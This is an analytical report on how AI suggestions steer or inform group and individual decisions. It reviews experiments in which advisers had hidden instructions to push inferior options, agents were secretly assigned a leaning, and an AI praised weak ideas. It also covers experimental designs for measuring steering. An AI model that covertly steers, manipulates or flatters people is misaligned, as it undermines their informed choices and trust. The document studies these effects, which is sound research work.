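# Whether AI suggestions steer group decisions or only inform them

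## What it means to steer a group rather than inform it

Teams, committees and boards now use AI tools to suggest what to work on, recommend options, summarise discussions and sometimes take part in them. Such a tool can change a group's decision by providing relevant facts. It can also change the decision merely by favouring one option or by how it describes the options. The same sentence of advice often does both. The two kinds of influence still need to be distinguished, because a group that has learned something is in a different position from one that has only moved towards the option its software favoured.

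Suppose a five-person hospital committee has money for one project, either shortening waits at the eye clinic or reducing missed appointments at the diabetes clinic. The members score both proposals against their own criteria, and the totals are equal. They ask their AI tool, which recommends the eye clinic project, and they fund it.

Whether the tool informed the committee or steered it depends on what the recommendation contained. Informing is a change in a decision that comes from relevant facts or reasons, whether the tool supplies them or helps members share their own. If the tool pointed out that some people on the eye clinic's list have a condition that can blind them within months, and nobody on the committee had known this, it informed the committee. The same is true if one member did know but mentioned it only when the tool asked. Steering is a change in a decision that follows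 the tool's leaning, emphasis or wording rather than new relevant information. If the tool wrote only that the eye clinic was the stronger choice, and would have written the same of the diabetes clinic had its training or instructions tipped it that way, it steered the committee.

A leaning is the option or direction that a tool favours. An experimenter may have assigned it, or it may already be present in the model without anyone having chosen it. Even without a recommendation, a leaning can appear through framing, which means presenting the same facts with a different emphasis, reference point or vocabulary. For example, a pilot scheme that worked at seven out of ten sites can also be described as one that failed at three. A leaning can also appear as an anchor, a first number or proposal that pulls later judgements towards it. If the tool opens with a budget of £200,000, the committee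 may well end up negotiating around that figure, wherever it came from.

An argument that is true but one-sided is harder to classify. Suppose the tool lists four real advantages of the eye clinic project, two of them new to the committee, and omits the equally real advantages of the diabetes clinic. The committee has learned something, but with a tool that leaned the other way it would have learned four different true things and funded the diabetes clinic. The members found the eye clinic attractive because of the facts they heard, and they heard only those facts because of the tool's leaning. In principle, one can separate the two influences by asking what the committee would have done with both lists. If it would still have chosen the eye clinic, the facts explain the decision, and if it would have been tied again, the tool's leaning does.

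AI suggestions may normally both steer and inform. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which the factual richness of a model's replies did more to persuade people than personalisation or a larger model did. If people are persuaded mostly by facts, a tool that argues for one side will often steer them by informing them selectively. The paper's own experiments, on 10,101 people taking part individually, show how hard it is to find a neutral baseline. Some participants talked to a model that argued for one view, while the comparison group read information cards that also favoured one side. The gap between the groups therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not the effect of the one-sidedness itself.

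### Three tests

The most direct way to test for steering is to set the tool's leaning by coin flip, so that it has nothing to do with the merits, and see whether decisions change with it. If committees whose tool was assigned to favor an eye clinic fund that clinic more often than committees whose tool was assigned to favor a diabetes clinic, the leaning made a difference, and the size of that gap is the steering effect. The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, which is useful because many committee decisions don't have one. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that research on over-reliance usually assumes a correct answer, since it looks for people accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. The test doesn't show how the leaning worked, because the gap would be the same whether committees found the tool's argument convincing or agreed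 with it to finish sooner.

A different test is whether the influence works through reasons that the group could examine. Akbulut and colleagues describe rational persuasion roughly as being open about the goal and offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so that the persuader succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. The warning about blindness passes this test easily. The switch from "worked at seven sites" to "failed at three" does not, because the change in wording gives nobody a reason to decide differently. It is harder to say what a group could examine when information has been left out. A committee can examine the four advantages on its screen, but it can examine the missing ones only if somebody suspects that they are missing.

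The remaining test is whether the group would endorse its choice once it knew of the influence. This test has the merit of leaving the verdict to the people who made the decision, but it is easy to apply badly, because approval from people who do not know about the influence counts for very little. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people a set of everyday financial or emotional decisions and an AI adviser. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, 87% of the people whose adviser had only the hidden instruction called it helpful, as did 79% of those whose adviser also had a repertoire of psychological tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. Without being asked, 13% of the first group and 29% of the second mentioned signs of an ulterior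 motive.

Hindsight does not always solve the problem. The AI company Anthropic searched user-rated conversations with its Claude models for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably than ordinary conversations. Ratings fell below the ordinary level when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or taken an action that was not really their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated the conversations favourably. All these users chose to leave feedback, so they may not be typical. Still, the false-belief cases show a weakness in the test, because an influence that changes people's beliefs also changes how they later judge it. The test works only for a group that knows about the influence and has the facts right. Members may also disagree. If three members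 of the hospital committee stand by the eye clinic and two feel cheated, it is not obvious that the group has endorsed the choice.

### When the tests give different answers

Herdağdelen and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes between these tests. They asked 50 analysts who specialised in working out causes from observational data to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and make a policy recommendation. Each analyst worked alone with an AI coding agent and had to make several analytical choices that had two defensible answers, such as whether to assess every farm in a cooperative or only the farms that had enrolled in the programme. For each choice, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know that anyone had assigned the agent's leaning. They chose the answer the agent favoured 86% of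 the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

By the coin-flip test this is a lot of steering, but the agents' methods look much more respectable. The agents could not misrepresent the data, and according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, they had to change position if the evidence went against the option they favoured. An analyst who followed such an agent followed an argument that a competent colleague might have made. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian commentary, makes the natural objection that following a convincing and methodologically sensible argument does not in itself mean surrendering one's intellectual autonomy.

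That seems right but incomplete. Rational persuasion also requires the persuader to be open about its goal, and the analysts could not know that the agent would have argued just as well for the opposite choice. When an expert learns that a colleague prefers one method, they learn that a competent person weighed the alternatives and chose it, which they could not learn from a coin flip.

The evidence does not settle whether the analysts endorsed the final recommendation. More than half rated it as more their own than the agent's, but someone can feel that a recommendation is their own and still not stand by it after hearing about the coin. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They could have repeated those points because a good argument persuaded them, or because they went along and later needed a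 justification. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open which happened.

It makes sense to use the tests for two different questions rather than treat them as rival definitions. Whether the tool steered anyone depends on the leaning, which the coin flip tests. The route and the endorsement help determine whether anyone should mind. The analysts could be steered by argument, and a person can reasonably mind that less than being steered by a trick of wording, while still wanting to know about it.

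### Persuasion, manipulation and steering without intent

Manipulation is a narrower idea, which Sabour and colleagues define as covert influence towards a hidden aim. They add that it often exploits a person's biases or emotional weak points. Akbulut and colleagues focus on the process, which deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation but coercion as separate, because it removes options by force. On either account, manipulation involves something like a purpose.

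An AI tool can steer a group without anyone intending it. A model's suggestions may favour familiar statistical methods, or projects that resemble the ones in its training data, and a committee that adopts those suggestions has changed course. The tool does not have to push. In its study of Claude conversations, Anthropic found that the people at risk mostly handed over the judgement themselves, asking what they should do and accepting the answer with little resistance.

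Searching for manipulative tricks is therefore a poor way to measure steering. Sabour and colleagues found that the advisers with psychological tactics moved people towards harmful options about as often as the advisers with only the hidden aim. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether the model changed people's minds. Both studies tested individuals rather than groups, but they suggest that an auditor could read every message the hospital's tool had sent, find no tricks, and still not know how far the tool had moved the committee.

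Steering is also not always bad. The hospital's two projects were equally good, so the committee lost nothing by following the tool, and it may have avoided a second meeting. Tossing a coin would have worked as well. Steering becomes a problem when many committees use the same tool. If two hundred hospitals each tossed a coin, they would fund about a hundred eye clinics and a hundred diabetes clinics, but if they all followed a model that favors eye clinics, they could fund two hundred of them without any single committee making a mistake.

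### What a group adds

All the measurements so far concern people deciding alone. A group has some decision-making processes that an individual lacks, and a leaning toward one option can enter the decision at more than one point.

Political theorists have long known that whoever controls a group's agenda can control the outcome without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the hospital committee adds a physiotherapy project to its list. Two members rank the projects eye clinic, diabetes clinic, physiotherapy. Two rank them diabetes clinic, physiotherapy, eye clinic. The fifth ranks them physiotherapy, eye clinic, diabetes clinic. In head-to-head votes, the eye clinic beats the diabetes clinic three to two, the diabetes clinic beats physiotherapy four to one, and physiotherapy beats the eye clinic three to two. If the committee votes on one pair and then sets the winner against the remaining project,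 the project that sits out the first vote always wins. An AI tool that drafts the order of votes therefore picks the winner without giving the members any argument to examine.

A tool can also determine which options reach the group's list. *Doing more but learning less* (2024) sets out an argument by the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett that researchers who rely on AI may come to favour the questions AI can help answer, while believing they are still exploring every testable hypothesis. This is a warning rather than a measured effect, but it describes a kind of steering that is especially hard for a group's members to notice, because they see only the options that made the list.

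The older idea of nudging also helps here. A nudge changes how options appear to a person, for instance by making one the default, but leaves every option available. This describes the order of a list or a pre-ticked box quite well. It fits less well when the tool can answer objections, which a default setting cannot do.

Discussion can reduce a tool's influence or increase it. A member may know the fact that the tool left out. But members may also repeat the tool's arguments without mentioning the tool, as the analysts did with an agent's arguments when writing alone. In a meeting, colleagues would take such an argument for the speaker's own opinion. If two members had consulted the same tool beforehand, the rest of the committee might mistake their agreement for two independent judgments.

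The decision rule also affects how much the tool changes the outcome. Suppose the tool's leaning raises each member's chance of backing the eye clinic from 50% to 60%, and all five vote independently. Under simple majority, the eye clinic's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 68%, a larger increase than in any one member's vote. If all five must agree, its chance rises from about 3% to 8%, and usually nobody gets any money. Real members talk before they vote, so their votes aren't independent and the true figures would differ. Members also share responsibility for the result, and each may suppose that somebody else has checked the tool's work.

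The job a group gives an AI tool determines where the tool's leaning enters the decision. A proposer of topics suggests focus areas, meaning the subjects, problems or projects the group should attend to, so its leaning takes effect before there is anything to vote on. An adviser recommends an option from an existing list, as the hospital's tool did. A facilitator summarises, asks questions or prompts members, but has no vote. Its leaning can affect whose points go into the summary and who gets a follow-up question. A tool that acts as a member contributes its own opinions and sometimes votes. One product can do several of these jobs in a single afternoon, and a committee that allows for a leaning in its recommendations may overlook the leaning in the minutes it writes.

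## How experiments tell steering from informing

The simplest way to study an AI tool's influence is to give the tool to some groups and not to others. Suppose researchers recruit 200 hospital committees, each choosing whether to fund an eye clinic or a diabetes clinic, and give half of them a tool. Seventy of the hundred committees with the tool fund the eye clinic, compared with fifty of the hundred without it. The tool very probably made a difference, but it may have done so by mentioning the risk of blindness, by keeping the members talking until somebody who already knew about that risk spoke up, or by just calling the eye clinic the stronger choice. Only the last of these would be steering, and the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of better information and longer discussion.

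The comparison can also miss steering altogether. If the tool favoured the eye clinic in half its conversations and the diabetes clinic in the other half, and every committee followed its suggestions, fifty committees in a hundred would fund the eye clinic, the same number as without AI.

Experimenters therefore add elements to the design, each of which rules out a rival explanation. Nobody appears to have combined all these elements in one experiment on groups.

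### What each element rules out

If one option is plainly better, a committee that takes the tool's advice may have recognised that the advice was good. Experiments can rule out that explanation by offering options of equal merit. Sabour and colleagues instead gave each person one good option and three harmful ones, because they wanted to know whether an adviser could lead people to do worse. In their emotional scenarios, people with the neutral adviser switched to the best option in 28% of cases. The design cannot show how much of this switching was due to good reasons and how much to the adviser's preference.

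It is hard to design options of equal merit. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, came close in an experiment on 240 people with some experience of investing, each working alone. Participants ranked three anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI that argued for its own ranking, and then ranked them again. The market data were real, and each company came with a case for buying and a case against. Participants' first answers included all six possible rankings, so no order was obviously right. Still, their average stated likelihood of investing, on a scale from 0 to 100, ranged from 51 for one company to 69 for another. Participants may not see options as balanced even when researchers do, which is one reason to also randomise which option the tool favours.

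Random assignment also separates the AI's leaning from what users seem to want. Without it, an AI that agrees with its users would look as though it had persuaded them. Rahman and colleagues rotated through the six rankings as people arrived, so each version of their AI argued for each ranking exactly ten times. In the experiment on analysts, the AI's leaning was set in a hidden system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes.

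Researchers who assign a leaning to an AI tool can measure how far people follow it, but not which way commercial tools lean when they are not told to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied three-person groups discussing how to divide a donation budget between charities. The AI facilitator had no assigned favourite. The researchers could compare allocations across facilitators and with those of unaided groups, but not between facilitators with opposite leanings. Their evidence of steering also came from an exploratory analysis, and a search across nine charities will usually find some shift in allocations by chance.

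Registering an analysis plan in advance guards against that sort of search. KIberblick points out that the plan for the analyst experiment was registered only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a small problem for the main result, since the coin flip largely determines the comparison, and a larger one for anything the researchers had more freedom to define.

Recording opinions before the AI makes its suggestion prevents researchers from mistaking agreement for influence. In the stock experiment, 35 of the 240 people had already chosen the AI's exact ranking before they saw it, close to the 40 expected by chance. If researchers had counted only the matches at the end, they would have attributed all of these to the AI. Because Rahman and colleagues had recorded the first rankings, they could measure how far people's rankings moved. They added up how many places each company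 would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, which for three companies gives a distance of 0, 2 or 4.

People started at an average distance of 2.65 from the AI's ranking. Because that ranking was arbitrary, reshuffling their lists at random would have left them just as far away on average, at about 2.67. Instead, they ended about one place closer, even when the AI did not tailor its arguments to their circumstances. This is fairly clean evidence that the AI's ranking, together with the arguments for it, changed the rankings of people who were deciding alone.

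In group experiments, researchers have to record each member's opinion separately. Parisi and colleagues had every member divide the budget privately before a five-minute discussion and again afterwards. But people who have written down an opinion may feel obliged to defend it, so the measured influence could be smaller than in an ordinary meeting. Skipping the first private division in a random subset of groups would show how much this matters.

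Groups also change their minds without AI. An arm with no AI shows how often, provided that people are assigned to it at random. In the analyst experiment, 11 people chose to work without the agent. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it, but Mediafax reports that the 11 also had less experience on average. Even with random assignment, a smaller problem remains, because a tool adds interruptions and text to read as well as advice. A tool that posts only neutral remarks would make a closer comparison.

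If an AI facilitator does not know the right answer, it cannot have supplied it to the group. Experiments with such facilitators usually give the group a hidden-profile task, a problem whose best answer emerges only if members pool facts that each holds privately. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) traces the method to the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, and explains that a group cannot solve such a problem just by voting or by averaging its members' preferences.

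*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) used a hiring task of this kind with 138 three-person groups. For each candidate, all members saw the same four facts, and each member also saw two that nobody else had. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The LLM facilitator could not see any of these facts, yet groups with one agreed on the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without one.

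This design also makes blind steering an unlikely explanation for the improvement. If the facilitator had favoured a candidate at random and every group had followed its lead, only a third of the groups would have been right. However, the design doesn't rule out steering based on the chat, which the facilitator read. Once members had typed in enough facts, it could have identified the candidate who was ahead and favoured that person in its summaries.

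Experiments can rule out new information as the reason one group changes its mind more than another by giving both groups the same facts with a different emphasis. Rahman and colleagues had the AI tie its arguments to the lives and values of half the participants, such as their job, age or income, while the others heard the case in general terms. The evidence, the recommended ranking and the order of the argument stayed the same. The researchers used a separate language model to check the transcripts and found that the AI had used an equivalent share of the evidence with both groups. Of the people who heard the tailored version, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. The tailored group also moved further towards the AI's ranking.

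The AI used details such as a person's age to support whichever of the six rankings came up in the rotation. Somebody near retirement does have reason to worry about risk, but age cannot be a good reason for all six rankings. A better reason to be cautious about calling this steering is that the tailored arguments made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in the AI's top choice, even though these arguments led people to reorder their lists more often than the general version did.

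Finally, an experiment can give everyone identical text and change only the name on it. This separates the content of advice from the authority of its source. It can also help detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. If a hospital committee responded the same way to a memo whether it came from its AI tool or its finance officer, the machine's authority would be a poor explanation for the result, but the memo might still have informed or steered the members.

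### The steering effect

Once chance has assigned the leaning, the measurement itself is short. For two options, A and B, the steering effect is

S = P(A | leans to A) − P(A | leans to B)

where P(A | leans to A) is the probability that a group chooses A when its tool leans to A. Herdağdelen and colleagues call the same quantity the flip rate.

Many reports give a follow rate instead, the share of decisions that match the tool's leaning. The two are easy to convert. Let f_A be the follow rate among groups whose tool leans to A, and f_B the follow rate among groups whose tool leans to B. Then P(A | leans to A) is f_A. With only two options, a group that does not choose B must choose A, so P(A | leans to B) is 1 − f_B. Substituting both into the definition gives

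S = f_A − (1 − f_B) = f_A + f_B − 1 = 2f − 1

where f is the mean of the two follow rates. A tool that nobody heeds has f = 0.5 and S = 0, and a tool that everybody obeys has f = 1 and S = 1. The analysts' follow rate of 86% therefore corresponds to a steering effect of 72 percentage points, which is the figure that Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

In an invented experiment with 100 teams, the tool leans to A for 50 teams and to B for the other 50. In the first group, 35 teams choose A, so the follow rate is 0.70. In the second, 20 teams choose A and 30 follow the tool to B, so the follow rate is 0.60. The mean follow rate is 0.65, and S, the difference between the two groups' shares choosing A, is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. With so few teams the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.49.

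If no team does the opposite of what the tool suggests out of contrariness, the figures imply that the tool steered 30% of these teams. Another 40% would have chosen A whichever option the tool suggested, and the remaining 30% would have chosen B. So although 65% of teams chose what the tool suggested, more than half of those would have made the same choice anyway.

The formula uses the mean of the two follow rates, which can differ from the overall share of matches. Suppose 80 teams have a tool that leans to A, 20 have one that leans to B, and 80% of teams in each arm choose A. Then 64 teams match the tool in the larger arm and 4 in the smaller, or 68 of 100 in total. Putting 0.68 into the formula gives a steering effect of 0.36 when the true effect is zero. The conversion also fails with three or more options, because a team that rejects B may choose C.

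A no-AI arm shows how much of the effect came from each leaning, which S does not. If 55% of unaided teams choose A, the AI's leaning moved teams about equally in both directions. If 70% do, the leaning towards A had no effect and the whole effect came from the leaning towards B. An organisation would want to know which is true, especially if its own tool always leans the same way.

### Reasons or emphasis

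S measures the total effect of the AI's leaning, including the effect of any reasons the AI gives for it. In the stock experiment, for example, the AI defended its ranking with figures. A steering effect of 0.30 could therefore come entirely from such reasons, or entirely from members agreeing with whatever the AI recommended.

A factorial design, which varies two things independently, could separate steering from informing. The experimenter would prepare two sets of true facts, one favouring A and the other favouring B, and give each group only one set. Separately, the tool's wording would favour A or B through its order, tone and emphasis. That makes four versions of the tool, and in two of them the facts and the wording favour different options. The table shows invented results, as the percentage of groups that choose A.

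| | Wording favours A | Wording favours B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts favour A | 75% | 65% |
| Facts favour B | 40% | 30% |

Changing the facts moves the average from 35% to 70%, an effect of 35 points. Changing the wording moves it from 47.5% to 57.5%, an effect of 10 points. An ordinary coin-flip experiment in which the tool promotes one option compares only the top left cell with the bottom right, a gap of 45 points. Because that gap is always the sum of the two effects, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. In this case, most of the influence would have come from the choice of facts. Another arm that gave groups both sets of facts in neutral wording would show what they choose when nobody has selected the facts for them.

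Nobody appears to have run this design on groups. The stock experiment comes closest, but it tested individuals, and it varied the emphasis while giving everyone the same evidence. Part of the problem is the cost of recruiting enough participants. With results like those in the table, an experimenter would need roughly 700 groups of three, or about 2,100 people, for an 80% chance of detecting the wording effect. The hiring experiment had 138 groups, and the larger of the two charity experiments had 675 people, which makes 225 groups of three.

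A debriefing test, which puts the endorsement test into practice, would take far fewer resources. After the group has decided, the experimenter tells its members that a coin flip determined which option the tool favored and that the tool would have supported the other just as strongly, then lets them decide again.

Some groups will change their minds whenever they can vote again, so half of the groups should take the second vote without being told about the coin, as a comparison. If the steering effect stays at 0.30 in those groups and drops to 0.10 in the groups that are told, then two-thirds of the effect depended on members not knowing that the leaning was arbitrary. The remaining third would be harder to interpret, because some groups may have heard an argument that still seems good to them, and others may dislike going back on a decision.

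No experiment seems to have included this second decision. Three studies debriefed their participants but did not record whether they would still stand by their choices. Rahman and colleagues told participants at the end that the AI's ranking had been fixed in advance, and offered to delete their data, but they do not describe asking for a new ranking. Sabour and colleagues explained the purpose of the study and which options had been best. Akbulut and colleagues used a video followed by a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood the debriefing.

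### Why the group is the unit of analysis

After three people discuss a decision, their votes are not three independent pieces of evidence about it, because one member may have persuaded the other two. If that happened, researchers who count three votes for A are partly counting the same event three times.

The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of members in each group and ρ is the within-group correlation. ρ is 0 when members of the same group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 when they always give the same answer. With three members per group and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so an experiment with 300 people provides as much information as 150 people deciding independently. If members always agreed, it would provide only as much as 100, the number of groups.

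Ignoring the correlation between votes in the same group can make noise look like a finding. Suppose an experiment has 300 people in each arm and finds a steering effect of 10 percentage points, with about half of all votes going to A. If the analysis treats people as independent, the effect is about 2.4 standard errors from zero, which most journals would accept as significant. With a design effect of 2 to account for the correlation, the effect is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, which most journals would not accept as significant.

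If the outcome is a single group decision, researchers can avoid the correction by treating each group as one data point. Córdova and colleagues assigned whole groups to each condition and scored one decision per group, so their 414 participants supplied 138 data points. Having fewer data points makes the result less precise. They estimate that a facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.69, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28.

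Parisi and colleagues also treat the three-person group as the independent unit and calculated their sample size in groups. They recovered some precision by putting every group through three rounds under different conditions, so that each group served as its own comparison. Even so, by their formula, the larger study needed 264 groups, but its 675 participants made up 225.

Experiments should also randomly assign the tool to whole groups. If only one member of a committee has an AI adviser, the others will hear its arguments as soon as that member speaks. Comparing members with and without the tool would then understate its influence, possibly by a lot.

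### Following an influence through the discussion

Outcomes show that a decision changed but reveal little about how. To find out, researchers use process measures, which track what happens between the AI's first message and the group's decision.

Córdova and colleagues coded all 3,655 of their participants' messages, noting which candidate and which fact each one mentioned and whether it asked for information, supplied it or signalled agreement. This let them check whether members had pooled what they knew. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. This fits the view that the tool informed the decision by getting members to share what they knew.

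Groups whose members each had a private facilitator averaged 1.9, too close to 1.7 to count as a difference, yet they chose correctly just as often. Something besides sharing private facts must have helped them. Groups with either kind of facilitator also sent more messages of agreement and voted unanimously more often. Since Córdova and colleagues scored a group as correct only when all three members voted for the right candidate, part of the gain may have come from getting a hesitant third member to join the other two.

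Another process measure is to trace ideas from the AI's text into people's own explanations, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with the analysts. A match is weak evidence by itself, because people can think of an obvious argument without help. The evidence is stronger if people whose tool leaned the other way rarely make the same argument, and random assignment already provides that comparison. In a group, the researcher can also record who raised a point first and whether it had already appeared on the screen.

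Changes from a first opinion are hard to interpret without a similar comparison. Analysts who stated a preference before hearing the agent's case changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed.

People are often wrong about whether the tool influenced them, so asking them can't replace an experiment, even though it would be much easier. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers altered the asking prices on property listings. The false prices anchored estate agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as strongly as they anchored undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, similarly argues from the analysts' case that people's own accounts of how much they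 relied on AI give an incomplete picture.

Participants' satisfaction with an AI is also a poor guide to whether it steered them. In the charity experiments, participants said that AI facilitators made discussion more inclusive, but participation in the transcripts was no more equal. In the stock experiment, tailored arguments changed more rankings but did not detectably change how correct, trustworthy or intelligent people thought the AI was. People whose rankings began furthest from the AI's moved furthest towards it, partly because they had more room to move, yet they rated its advice as less correct.

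The same investors did report more influence from the tailored arguments when Rahman and colleagues asked them directly, so the question is still worth including. It is harder to answer after a meeting, because members may have heard the AI's arguments only from one another.

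## Suggested focus areas and what teams choose to work on

The hospital committee in the earlier example consulted its AI tool about two projects that somebody had already put forward. A tool that suggests focus areas helps draw up the list of options, so it can change what a team does without recommending anything.

### From the list to the choice

The tool lists some of the possible projects. The team considers those and any others its members think of, then picks one. The team can't pick a project that the tool doesn't list and no member thinks of, however good it is.

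Suppose a hospital could take on any of twelve equally good projects, and its tool lists four. The team considers those four and thinks of only three others. If it picks at random among the seven, it has a 57% chance of choosing a listed project, compared with 33% if it had considered all twelve. Each listed project has a 14% chance of being chosen, while each of the other eight has about a 5% chance, because someone has to think of it first. Each listed project is therefore more than two and a half times as likely to be chosen as an unlisted one, even though the tool gives no argument for it.

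Good judgement in the final choice does not remove this effect. Suppose the projects differ in merit and the team always recognises the best one it has considered. If merit played no part in which seven came up, the best of them is equally likely to be any of the seven, so a listed project still wins 4 times in 7. The team's reasons for preferring the winner to the other six would be sound, but they would not explain why five projects never came up.

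A list of four suggested focus areas can both inform a team and steer it, as a true but one-sided argument can. The team may learn of a worthwhile project for the first time, but a different list might have led it to choose another project.

The list's effect depends largely on whether it adds to the members' own ideas or replaces them. Suppose the team would have thought of five projects unaided. If the list brings that to seven, the chance that the team considers the best of the twelve rises from 42% to 58%, even if the tool's suggestions are unrelated to merit. If the members instead read the four suggestions and add only one idea of their own, they still consider five projects, but 80% of their choices now fall on the tool's list.

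Real lists of AI suggestions are probably less varied than a random draw. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five language models and five agent frameworks (systems that let a model work through a task in several steps) to generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more concentrated than human-written papers in the same research areas, and they stayed much closer to the agents' starting literature than later human work did. The result describes what a tool might put on a list, but not what a team would do with it, because nobody had to choose among the ideas.

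### Whether people take up suggested topics

The clearest evidence that people take up an AI's topics comes from individuals writing essays. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment in which people wrote a short opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Of these writers, 462 had no AI, and the others had an assistant that proposed the next words whenever they paused for about two seconds. The experimenters made the assistant favourable to social media for 423 writers and critical of it for 406. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and the essays into twenty topics.

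Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. Writers worded about half of that text themselves rather than just accepting the AI's sentences. Across all topics and both assistants, how often the AI suggested a topic accounted for 85% of the variation in how much people wrote about it.

That figure probably overstates the AI's influence, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. Someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. The same problem affects the finding that writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable, because the experimenters set each one's stance. Compared with people who had no AI, writers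 with the favourable assistant gave more space to benefits such as global connections, and writers with the critical one gave more to harms such as bullying.

Bhat and colleagues also concluded that people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics. They plotted every sentence so that those with similar meanings would appear close together. Sentences written with an assistant clustered on one side of the plot or the other, depending on the assistant's stance, while those written without AI spread across the whole plot. This evidence is suggestive, but they judged breadth by looking at a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, instead of measuring it. Each assistant also argued only one side, and a tool that offered points for and against might not have narrowed the range of topics.

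Bhat and colleagues ran the task again with 19 new participants and interviewed each of them over a replay of the session to find out what happened as they wrote. Some described the AI's ideas crowding out their own. One trained writer typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Others gained ideas from the suggestions, including one who said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without them.

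The participants generally felt in control because they could reject or rewrite any of the AI's suggestions. But Bhat and colleagues point out that participants could not choose which suggestions they saw. Similarly, a team given a list of four suggested projects can reject or change any of them, but it does not choose which four are on the list.

There are good reasons not to apply the numbers to teams. The assistant was designed to be opinionated and interrupted people constantly, whereas many teams see suggestions only when they ask for them. An essay also has room for several topics, so a writer can add a suggested one without giving up much, while a team with money for only one project has to give up the others.

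### When suggestions widen the view

People tend to look for ideas in the field they know, and a tool trained on text from many fields may help them look beyond it. The strongest evidence for this comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In one-day online workshops in 2024, they worked on real problems from their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on the language model GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Everyone had to produce five ideas, choose one and develop it into a proposal.

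Evaluators rated how technical each proposal was without knowing how it had been produced. Among people working alone without AI, the researchers tended to write technical proposals and the commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, that difference disappeared and the proposals were more balanced. Individuals with AI also scored, on average, 0.37 standard deviations higher for quality than individuals without it. Even employees who rarely worked on new products improved by about a third of a standard deviation when they worked alone with AI.

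The results for pairs are less clear. Proposals from the 115 pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, perhaps because they reflected the more influential member's speciality. Those from the 126 pairs with AI formed a single cluster nearer the middle. The bimodality coefficient, used to measure this contrast, was 0.564 without AI and 0.482 with it. A flat distribution scores about 0.556, so the distribution for pairs without AI only just qualifies as having two peaks. Pairs with AI also scored somewhat higher for quality, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

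The AI may well have informed these employees by giving each of them the other side's knowledge, but the experiment can't confirm this because it randomised access to the tool, not the kind of proposal the tool tends to suggest. If GPT-4 tends to produce proposals that mix technical and commercial elements, people who followed it would have shown the same pattern. A substantial share of individuals and pairs submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI, although some kept none of its text. The balance in proposals copied mostly from the AI may therefore have come from the model.

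The experiment also can't show whether AI adds to people's own ideas or replaces them, because everyone had to submit exactly five. AI did make those five better on average, but people with AI were worse at choosing among them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Random picking would achieve 20%. *The Cybernetic Teammate* offers some possible reasons, including that the AI praised weak ideas and that people understood ideas less well when they had not worked them out themselves. The ideas that people with AI chose were still better on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

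The proposals written with AI were also more similar in meaning than those written without it. The gap in quality between each participant's best and worst ideas stayed about the same, so the AI was not just evening out their quality. An employee can therefore consider ideas from outside their speciality while the company receives less varied proposals, particularly if many teams use the same model.

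### Taking projects off the list

An AI can also influence what a team works on by advising it on what to drop. This matters most when there are too many proposals for anyone to read closely. MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, received 531 applications for its 2024 health challenge. Its screeners typically reject about half of applications before any outside judge sees them.

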